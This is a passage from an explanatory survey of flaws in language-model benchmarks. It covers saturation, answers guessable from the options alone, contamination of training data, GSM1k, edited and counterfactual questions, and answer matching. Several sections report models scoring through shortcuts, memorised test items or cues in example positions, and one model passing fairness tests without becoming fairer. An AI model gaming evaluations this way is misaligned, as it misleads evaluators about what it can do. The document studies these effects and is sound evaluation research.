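Akhtar and colleagues also looked for what makes benchmarks saturate. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

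Saturation can be a good sign. BIG-bench includes three-digit addition, and if five models get every sum right, including sums they have never seen, the test can no longer rank them because they have all mastered the skill. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral and consider it a problem only when scores bunch together for some other reason. The test may have too few questions to reveal a real difference, or faulty questions may keep every model below 100%.

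An evaluator needs evidence from outside the score to tell these cases apart. *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence for BBQ. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 79.9% before any extra training. It scored about 93% after training on a single BBQ example, and about 99% when the researchers put that example in the prompt instead. They found that the model reached these scores without becoming any fairer.

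## Finding the answer in the options without the question

One school science question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro these options without the question. It chose the car engine, which is correct, and wrote that the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. The model chose the glass bottle, because the other three have to do with heating or preserving.

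Without a list of options, anyone asked to name an object would need to know what an exothermic reaction is. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this as the difference between generating an answer and discriminating between answers. A model that generates an answer has to find a correct text among all the texts it could write, while a model that discriminates only needs some difference between the correct option and the wrong ones, which may have nothing to do with the question.

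Correct and wrong options can differ in wording, for example if a machine with a recognisable style wrote the wrong ones. They can also differ in length. Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, scored 72% on HellaSwag when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the correct option was often the odd one out among four. Its makers released a new version with only one wrong option per question, but Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options alone, and it still got 83% right, where chance is 50%.

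### The origin of the test in natural language inference

Researchers first ran this kind of test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one sentence of each kind for each caption. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote that there are at least three people there (follows), that she is not taking money for her sticks (contradicts), and that she sells them to help provide for her family (neither).

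In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions, using only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53%.

The classifier could do this because the workers had taken shortcuts when writing the sentences. They often wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody", neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and sentences that followed from the original by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Half of the sentences with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example reworded a description of two dogs running through a field to say that there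 were animals outdoors.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that did see the captions. The best scored 93% on the items the simple classifier had answered correctly and 73% on the rest. This suggests that the models used the same cues, although the first group may also have been easier for other reasons. Deleting those items might not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction.

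Sentences written by language models also contain such cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could label these sentences without the captions too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that language models produce many of the same cues.

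### How the choices-only test works

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the evaluator withholds the question and keeps the options. The usual procedure for an existing model is:

1. Remove the question from each item, leaving the lettered options and a request for an answer.
2. Either put a few solved examples in front, also without their questions, or tell the model to choose by any strategy it likes.
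3. Record the letter it chooses and compute its choices-only accuracy.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of random guessing, or of always choosing the most common correct letter.
5. Give the same model the complete items, to see how much the question adds.

This is the prompted version. In the trained version, the researchers train a classifier on many sets of options with the correct one marked, then test it on sets it has not seen. This measures how well a system can pick the correct option after learning patterns in the benchmark's options, while the prompted version measures how well a model can do so without that training, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

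### What prompted models get from the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that language models prompted with only a few examples could pick out correct answers from the options alone. They tested four open models, including Llama 2 70B, on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 reached 58.5% accuracy.

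The researchers also tested how the models found the correct answer without the question. To test for memory, they used prompts that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could answer, such as the question followed by four copies of the correct option. The models beat the baseline only once in these tests, by a small margin. To test for cues in single options, the researchers had the models judge each option alone as true or false. A model that called two options true, one of them the correct one, earned half a point. On MMLU and ARC, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing the options.

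A model that sees only the answer options might work out what the question must have been. Balepur and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 2 to guess the missing ARC question and then answer it. In 43 cases, it picked the correct option and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the real one.

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute models' success without the question to contamination instead. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks and avoided chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU from the options alone. Shuffling the options barely changed the models' scores. But when they replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, Qwen2-72B's score fell to 35.3%. They conclude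 that models remember particular combinations of options.

New wrong options would also make it harder to guess the question or spot the odd one out, so the drop is not conclusive. A training experiment gives stronger evidence that contamination can produce high choices-only scores. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the test questions from 15 MMLU subjects, and its choices-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 others. The smaller rise suggests that the model also learned cues that carry over to new questions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the test an ordinary model has memorised. Neither do the earlier memory tests, since a model might recognise the text of a correct answer without remembering its letter.

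Cao and colleagues also propose using the test to detect contamination. It would flag a question if a model could repeatedly answer it from shuffled options. They trained a model on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, and their method distinguished these well from 5,000 MMLU questions the model had not trained on. But HellaSwag's options are much easier to tell apart than MMLU's. Training on HellaSwag teaches a model to recognise the correct ending even in new questions, so the method might have flagged HellaSwag questions that were not in the training data. A fairer comparison would have used HellaSwag questions for both groups.

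### The HellaSwag audit and GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues ran the prompted test on HellaSwag as part of a wider audit. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. In 84.5% of the questions, it found nonsense in at least one wrong ending, but it found nonsense in the correct ending in only 1.5%. In 21%, it judged another ending to be as good as the correct one. These are one model's judgements, but they suggest that the scene is often unnecessary because a model can rule out an absurd ending without it.

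Without the scene, ten models all scored well above chance, and on 18% of the questions all ten were right. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the scene, 68% of a model's choices stayed the same on average, and the results were similar when they replaced it with the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor". They infer that the scene is not decisive in about 68% of cases.

That inference is much more reliable for weak models than for strong ones. Pythia 1B, a small research model, was right 46% of the time with the scene and 37% without it. Unrelated answers with those accuracies would agree about 28% of the time, but the model's answers agreed 71% of the time, so the scene usually didn't change its choice. Qwen-2.5 32B, when it generated its answers, was right 92% of the time with the scene and 70% without it. Unrelated answers with those accuracies would agree about 65% of the time because both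 are usually correct. The actual figure was 70%, which is too close to 65% to show much about whether Qwen used the scene.

The researchers then filtered the questions to make GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, nonsense or several good answers, questions whose endings differed greatly in length, and questions that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the scene. This left 1,525 questions, 15% of the original set. The smaller models scored below chance on these when they saw only the endings.

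GoldenSwag passes the prompted test but does badly when a model is trained to pick the correct option without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way, and it reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The filtering may have created new cues, a risk Gururangan and colleagues had warned about. For example, Chizhov and colleagues dropped items whose correct ending was the longest and more than 15% longer than the shortest. A classifier can therefore rule out the longest ending in any remaining item where the lengths differ by that much.

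### What a trained classifier can find

| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier trained on options | Model prompted with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 49% (Qwen2-72B) |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 23% (Qwen3-4B) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 75% (InternLM-2.5-7B) |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | below 25% (smaller models) |

The trained results all come from Chandak and colleagues. The prompted results for MMLU and HellaSwag come from Cao and colleagues, who used different models. On MMLU-Pro both figures are for Qwen3-4B, and training nearly doubled its score. On MMLU the prompted model did better than the trained one, probably because it is 18 times larger and so contains more information about the subjects, or because its training data included some of the questions. A trained classifier's score is therefore a minimum, and a stronger classifier might score higher.

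MMLU-Pro shows that adding wrong options can make the answer easier to pick out without the question. It expanded MMLU's four options per question to up to ten, with the extra options written by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. This lowered the expected score from random guessing, but the trained classifier still scored slightly higher than on MMLU, perhaps because it could recognise GPT-4 Turbo's writing. Chandak and colleagues found a similar problem in SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA made with help from language models, where the classifier scored 34% when chance was 10%.

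### Reasoning models as test-takers

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more room to compare options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without reasoning. Given only the options, all 12 beat chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer without the question raised its accuracy only slightly.

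The researchers sorted 180 of the models' chains of thought from ARC by strategy. Some used shallow cues, as when one model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements (such as that spiders eat grass), described patterns or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

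Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that choices-only success is not always a flaw, since several of these strategies require knowledge that the benchmark is supposed to test. Working out the missing question from four options is difficult. But users rarely supply a list that contains the correct answer, so this skill may be of little help to them. The evidence also depends on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. Those accounts passed several consistency checks, but the checks do not prove that the accounts describe what caused the answers.

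Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked at what happens when the question is present. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks in several formats. In one, the model saw the options before it began to reason. In another, it had to write an answer without any options. To measure how much the options helped, they computed

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

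where A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without. If it knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 70% with the options, so E is 0.20, the 20 points that guessing doesn't explain.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first, and E was generally larger for reasoning models. One harmless explanation is that a model makes a small error and then picks the nearest option. Among reasoning models, this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which seeing the options turned a wrong answer into a right one.

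Raman and colleagues call the gain "exploitation", but the term includes some legitimate methods. A model might put each candidate number into an equation to see which one works, or recognise a name it could not recall. The options also show how precise an answer has to be. Without them, some numerical answers had too many digits, and the grading program marked them wrong. E measures how much easier the options make the test, and only part of that comes from flaws in how people wrote them.

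In another test, the models first worked out an answer and then chose from options in which "No other option is correct" sometimes replaced the right answer. Most models' accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 detected only 58% of the cases where the right answer was missing.

Raman and colleagues also tested models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro with only the options shown. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but reasoning models still scored higher on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU. On the same scale, Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scores 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro. Harder wrong options can therefore lower a prompted model's score while giving a trained model more to learn from.

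### Whether models use the shortcut when they see the question

A model that can answer without the question may still read it when it is there, just as a student who could guess half the answers from the options would normally still read the questions. It is therefore a mistake to treat the difference between ordinary accuracy and choices-only accuracy as the model's real knowledge.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this more directly. They used UnifiedQA, a collection of multiple-choice datasets, to build a contrast set, a group of questions for which shortcuts in the options should not help. Models that owed their high rank to those shortcuts should have ranked lower on the contrast set. The rankings showed no such drop, and the researchers found no model that they would call a "choices-only cheater".

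This is good evidence that the shortcuts did not determine which models ranked higher. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because a shortcut that helps every model equally would inflate all the scores without changing the ranking. It also predates the reasoning models that, in tests by Raman and colleagues, gained much from seeing the options.

Some evidence suggests that models do use simple cues. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers in 19 benchmarks, six of them BIG-bench tasks. The classifiers used only features such as single words, word pairs and readability scores, taken from the whole prompt, including the question. They did noticeably better than chance on nine of the benchmarks, although such features should not be enough to solve any of them.

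The researchers then looked at how 44 language models did on the same questions. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions that the classifiers had predicted correctly. The statistical evidence was moderate, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that those questions may have been easier. To show that a model relies on a cue, an evaluator would have to change only the cue and see whether the answer changes. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did this with the car engine, but only for a model that could not see the question.

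### Option order and labels

A model's answer can depend on the order and labels of the options as well as their text. Chizhov and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of this effect, both of which gave models the question. Gupta and colleagues changed the order of MMLU's options, and accuracy fell by around 10% for most models and by up to 27% for some. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with rare characters, which considerably changed the ranking of the models.

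A consistent drop in accuracy after the options are shuffled suggests that the original order was helping the models, possibly because they had seen it in training. A simple preference for option A would not explain the drop. Shuffling would help a model with that preference on some questions and hurt it on others, and the effects should roughly cancel out if the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions.

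Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, show that the solved examples in a prompt can also reveal the answer. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one of them arbitrarily marked correct. Nobody can know the answers, so scores should be near 25%. When the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in every question, including the five solved examples, several models scored above 95%. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were following the examples. That is reasonable when the questions are meaningless, but on a real benchmark it would earn points without any knowledge of the subject.

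Their remedy has three steps:

1. Put the same dash in front of every option, so that there are no letters to prefer.
2. Ask the model to write out the full text of its answer.
3. Use a small language model to measure how similar this text is to each option, and count the closest option as the model's choice.

On NonsenseQA, this lowered the typical score of each of the 13 open models by 12.5 to 52 points. Several scores fell close to 25%, but some stayed near 50%. The researchers then moved the correct answers around in five real benchmarks. Compared with using letters, the new method reduced the variance of a model's accuracy across these arrangements by two-thirds on average, lowered average accuracy only slightly, and took about 3% more computing time.

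The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the variance fell to about a ninth of its former level. On MMLU-Pro it hardly changed overall, falling for seven models and rising for six. Many models also did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order, whichever method the researchers used. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to reliance on position, but memory of the published questions could produce the same result. Because the model still sees all the options, the method doesn't prevent it from picking the correct answer for being the odd one out or longer than the rest.

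### Answer matching

Answer matching removes the options. A model receives only the question and writes an answer in its own words. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, this answer and the benchmark's reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the reference is "car engine", the matcher should accept "the engine of a car" and reject "a glass bottle". A small model can do this because it doesn't have to solve the question.

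Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. Qwen2.5-7B attempted the hardest problems, and the researchers compared the grades from several grading methods with the program's. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Method of grading | Agreement with the program (π) |
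|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze format | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter matcher with a reference answer did much better than a 671-billion-parameter judge without one. With ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were cases in which the model chose the correct option but could not produce the answer. Judging each option separately gave an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the low agreement between the two methods shows that they often counted the model as right on different problems.

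No program can check answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, so the researchers graded 800 responses from four leading models by hand, using web searches and calculators. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. This shows that the matchers compare answers well, but because the humans also worked from the reference answers, it doesn't show that those answers are right.

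The rankings on MMLU-Pro also changed when models had to write their own answers. Google's open model Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's chat models rose. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best one scored 60%. Models may still have room to improve on a nearly saturated benchmark if the options are removed, although open-ended benchmarks eventually saturate too.

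Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it cost less with some smaller matchers. Models write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first, find that their answer is not on the list, and then try again or go through the options one by one. Answer matching avoids this extra text, which can save more than the matcher costs.

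Its main limitation is that many questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. Others have several correct answers, and a matcher with a single reference answer would reject the rest. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they started with, and the remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit translation, summaries, proofs or most programming tasks, where good answers can differ too much for one reference to cover them.

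A model might also wrongly get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that a model that does well only on answer matching would raise suspicion. Answer matching also does not stop a model from recalling an answer from its training data.

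## Changing the question to separate recall from reasoning

Changing a detail of a question, such as the number of baps in MMLU's question about daps, can help separate recall from reasoning when the training data is secret. When the data is public, researchers can search it for the test questions. They can also write new questions of the same kind and check whether models do worse on them.

### How test questions get into training data

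Language models learn from web text, which includes benchmark questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of this text searchable and traced where the benchmark questions in it came from. Some were online before the benchmark existed, such as the practice exam questions in MMLU. Others spread later, when online quizzes or other benchmarks reused them, or when blog posts and research papers quoted them as examples, as happened with questions from BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA.

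To measure the overlap, Xu and colleagues cut each question into pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and computed the share of pieces that appear in a collection. They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80%. These are the results for up to 1,000 questions per benchmark:

| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline (web text up to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
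| MMLU | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0.9% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% |

DCLM-baseline covers about a decade of crawls, which probably explains why it contains more of MMLU than the single crawl does. In 83% of the dirty cases there, the correct answer appeared with the question in the same form as in the benchmark.

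A match does not show that a particular model trained on the page or remembers it. The search also requires exact matches, including capital letters, so it misses copies with small differences. That may be why it found none of HellaSwag's scenes, although more than half of them come from WikiHow, a public website.

Reworded copies are even harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. When they tried the filters that developers had described for models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, no single filter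 removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Some duplication is hard to avoid, since one MBPP exercise, flattening a nested list, is a standard task for anyone learning Python.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much reworded copies help. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. They estimated that such copies naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training items, and at that rate accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. They call this shallow generalisation because accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related benchmark. They also found no MuSR-like problems in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched, so the experiment shows what contamination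 at that rate could do, and Olmo 3's original MuSR score may be unaffected.

### Completing test questions from memory

Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, in this way on 513 MMLU questions. In one task, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the hidden one. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14% of the time. In another task, they removed a word from the question, and the models restored it 47% of the time. Using these tasks and a looser standard for the options, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

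This is probably a large overestimate. Language models learn by predicting words, and they can often infer a missing one from the rest of the sentence. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, "30" is a natural guess for the hidden one. Reddy and Karmakar compare the models' success with random guessing, which would almost never be right. A fairer comparison would use questions written after the models' training, because any success on those has to come from inference. Reproducing the exact wording of a long, unusual wrong option is much better evidence of memory. The test can also miss memorization, since a model may remember the correct answer without remembering the wrong ones.

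Their results for DeepSeek R1 look unreliable. The model never restored a word or an option exactly, and in a related test it scored 29% on original MMLU questions, barely above chance. These low scores seem more likely to come from a fault in how the researchers collected or read its answers than from a lack of ability.

### GSM1k: new problems of the same difficulty

Researchers can write a new test that matches the old one instead of looking for signs that a model has memorized the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems of this kind.

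People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended solutions, and the researchers dropped every problem on which the answers disagreed. This and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

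A lower score on GSM1k is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder, so they checked this in three ways:

- People tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
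- Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

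Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Its GSM8K score was therefore inflated, but memory can't account for most of that score.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, a mathematical model whose public training data includes a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a very high probability but had almost no drop. Math-Shepherd, one of the most affected models, assigned it a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked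 the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, without training on the test itself.

A matched test misses the effect of training on similar problems if that training raises scores on the old and new tests equally, as it did for both halves of MuSR. New problems also take a lot of work to write, and models may be trained on them once they are public. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

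### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Editing existing questions is cheaper, and the evaluator can choose exactly what changes. Here are four versions of the question about daps, without its options:

| Version | Correct answer | Model that recalls "40" |
|---|---|---|
| How many daps equal 42 baps? | 40 | Right |
| 42 baps are worth how many daps? | 40 | Right |
| How many daps equal 63 baps? | 60 | Wrong |
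| How many yaps equal 42 baps? | 70 | Wrong |

Rewording the question can expose a model that depends on the exact phrasing, but not one that recognises the question and recalls the answer, or one that ignores most of the text. To catch those models, an evaluator has to change something that matters, such as the number or the unit. New numbers require a new answer key, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out. Its method rewrites GSM8K problems so that the final answer stays the same, which saves work. However, a model that remembers only the final number could still pass.

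Several projects developed these ideas for earlier language models. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues released in 2019, tests natural language inference with pairs of sentences that share most of their words. "The judge was praised by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge praised the lawyer" but does not imply it, so a model that relies on shared words will get it wrong. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues turned such checks into a general procedure called CheckList, which separates edits that should not change the answer from edits that should shift it in a known direction. The same year, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to existing test questions, usually to change the correct answer.

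With edited questions, an evaluator can count how often a model gets both members of a pair right. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and scores 85% on the original versions and 85% on the edited ones, but gets both right in only 72 pairs:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 72 | 13 |
| **Original wrong** | 13 | 2 |

In this example, a model answers 85 of 100 original questions correctly, and 85 of their 100 edited versions. If each pair tested one skill that the model either had or lacked, it would get both versions right in about 85 pairs. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 72 pairs (0.85 × 0.85 × 100). The model is right on the edited version in 85% of the pairs where it got the original right and in 87% of the pairs where it got the original wrong, so a correct answer to one version does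 not predict a correct answer to the other.

The table does not show why. The model might be using a shortcut that works for only one version, or it might slip at random on 15% of all questions. Repeating the identical question would help tell these explanations apart.

### Winograd sentences with the meaning removed

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" is the trophy. In the other, "it" is too small, so "it" is the suitcase. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave a point only if a model solved both. This lowers the score expected from guessing from 50% to 25%, and a model that ignores the decisive word gets no points because it gives the same answer to both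 sentences.

After training on WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar sentences, the 2019 model RoBERTa-large solved 89.7% of the test sentences but only 79.4% of the pairs. These figures fit a total of 136 pairs, with both sentences right in 108, one right in 28, and none with both wrong. The two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, so in those 28 pairs the model chose the same object both times, even though the decisive word had changed.

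The researchers then made the sentences meaningless by either deleting both objects, which left "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or keeping only the last part, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It was right 60.7% of the time with the objects deleted and 64.9% with only the last part. Guessing would give 50%. On WinoGrande, whose makers had filtered out many such clues, both figures were about 53%.

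One likely clue is how often words occur together. Ananya gives the example of a tree that crashes through a roof, after which "it" has to be repaired. Training data contains many more sentences about repairing roofs than repairing trees. Such clues could explain part of RoBERTa's score, but the gap between 65% and 90% suggests it also used the rest of the sentence.

### Paraphrases

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested edits that should not change a model's answer. For each sentence pair that one of six natural language inference models had judged correctly, a separate language model wrote five paraphrases of one sentence. The researchers used a paraphrase only if the tested model judged that the paraphrase and the original implied each other. Two people checked 100 paraphrases and found 99% equivalent to the originals.

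On the type of data the models had been trained on, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the model's answer in 12.9% of cases. On other datasets, the average was 23.7%. About half of the changes on the first type of data were drastic, such as from "follows" to "contradicts". The models had classified the paraphrases as equivalent to the originals but still gave different answers, which is good evidence that they relied on something other than meaning.

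The rate for a single paraphrase is lower, because an answer counted as changed if any of five paraphrases changed it. On familiar data, the rate could be as low as 2.6%, if only one paraphrase in each affected group changed the answer. The highest figure in the study, 57.5%, comes from a dataset on which the model was right only 33% of the time, which is what guessing among three labels would give. Many of its correct answers were therefore probably luck and likely to change after any edit. On SNLI, where the models scored 84% to 89%, 13% to 24% of answers changed.

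### Counterfactual tasks

A larger edit changes one of a task's usual rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call this a counterfactual task. Their best-known example is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100. The procedure is the same in both bases, but a model that recalls the memorised base-10 sum will get the base-9 answer wrong.

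The researchers made 11 tasks of this kind. In one, the model had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In another, it had to work out what a program does in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. A model could fail because it didn't understand the new rule, so each task came with an easier check that it did. For base 9, the check was to name the next number.

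GPT-4 passed that check 90% of the time. With chain of thought, it solved 98.2% of two-digit additions in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. On the Python task, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, although it passed 91% of the checks. Familiarity seemed to matter, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare.

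Wu and colleagues conclude that models have some general skill but also depend on procedures tied to the usual version of a task. They credit models with general skill because models did better than chance on most counterfactual tasks, and models that were good at the usual version of a task tended to be good at the counterfactual one too.

GPT-4 also improved when the prompt contained solved examples. With 16 examples, it reached 88.4% in base 9, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Sixteen sums cover only a small part of the base-9 addition table, so they probably helped GPT-4 use an ability it already had. The original 38.6% was therefore a poor measure of what it could do. The models tested date from 2023 and are now many generations old.

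### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over its results

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways. All 25 models tended to do worse on the 5,000 new versions than on the 100 originals. In another test, the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

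Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison of new and original versions with 20 of the models. Their main objection is that the 50 versions of a problem are not independent tests. If a model finds one version hard, it will probably find the other 49 hard too, so the result depends heavily on which 100 problems the researchers picked. To allow for this, they used the statistical model

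log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u

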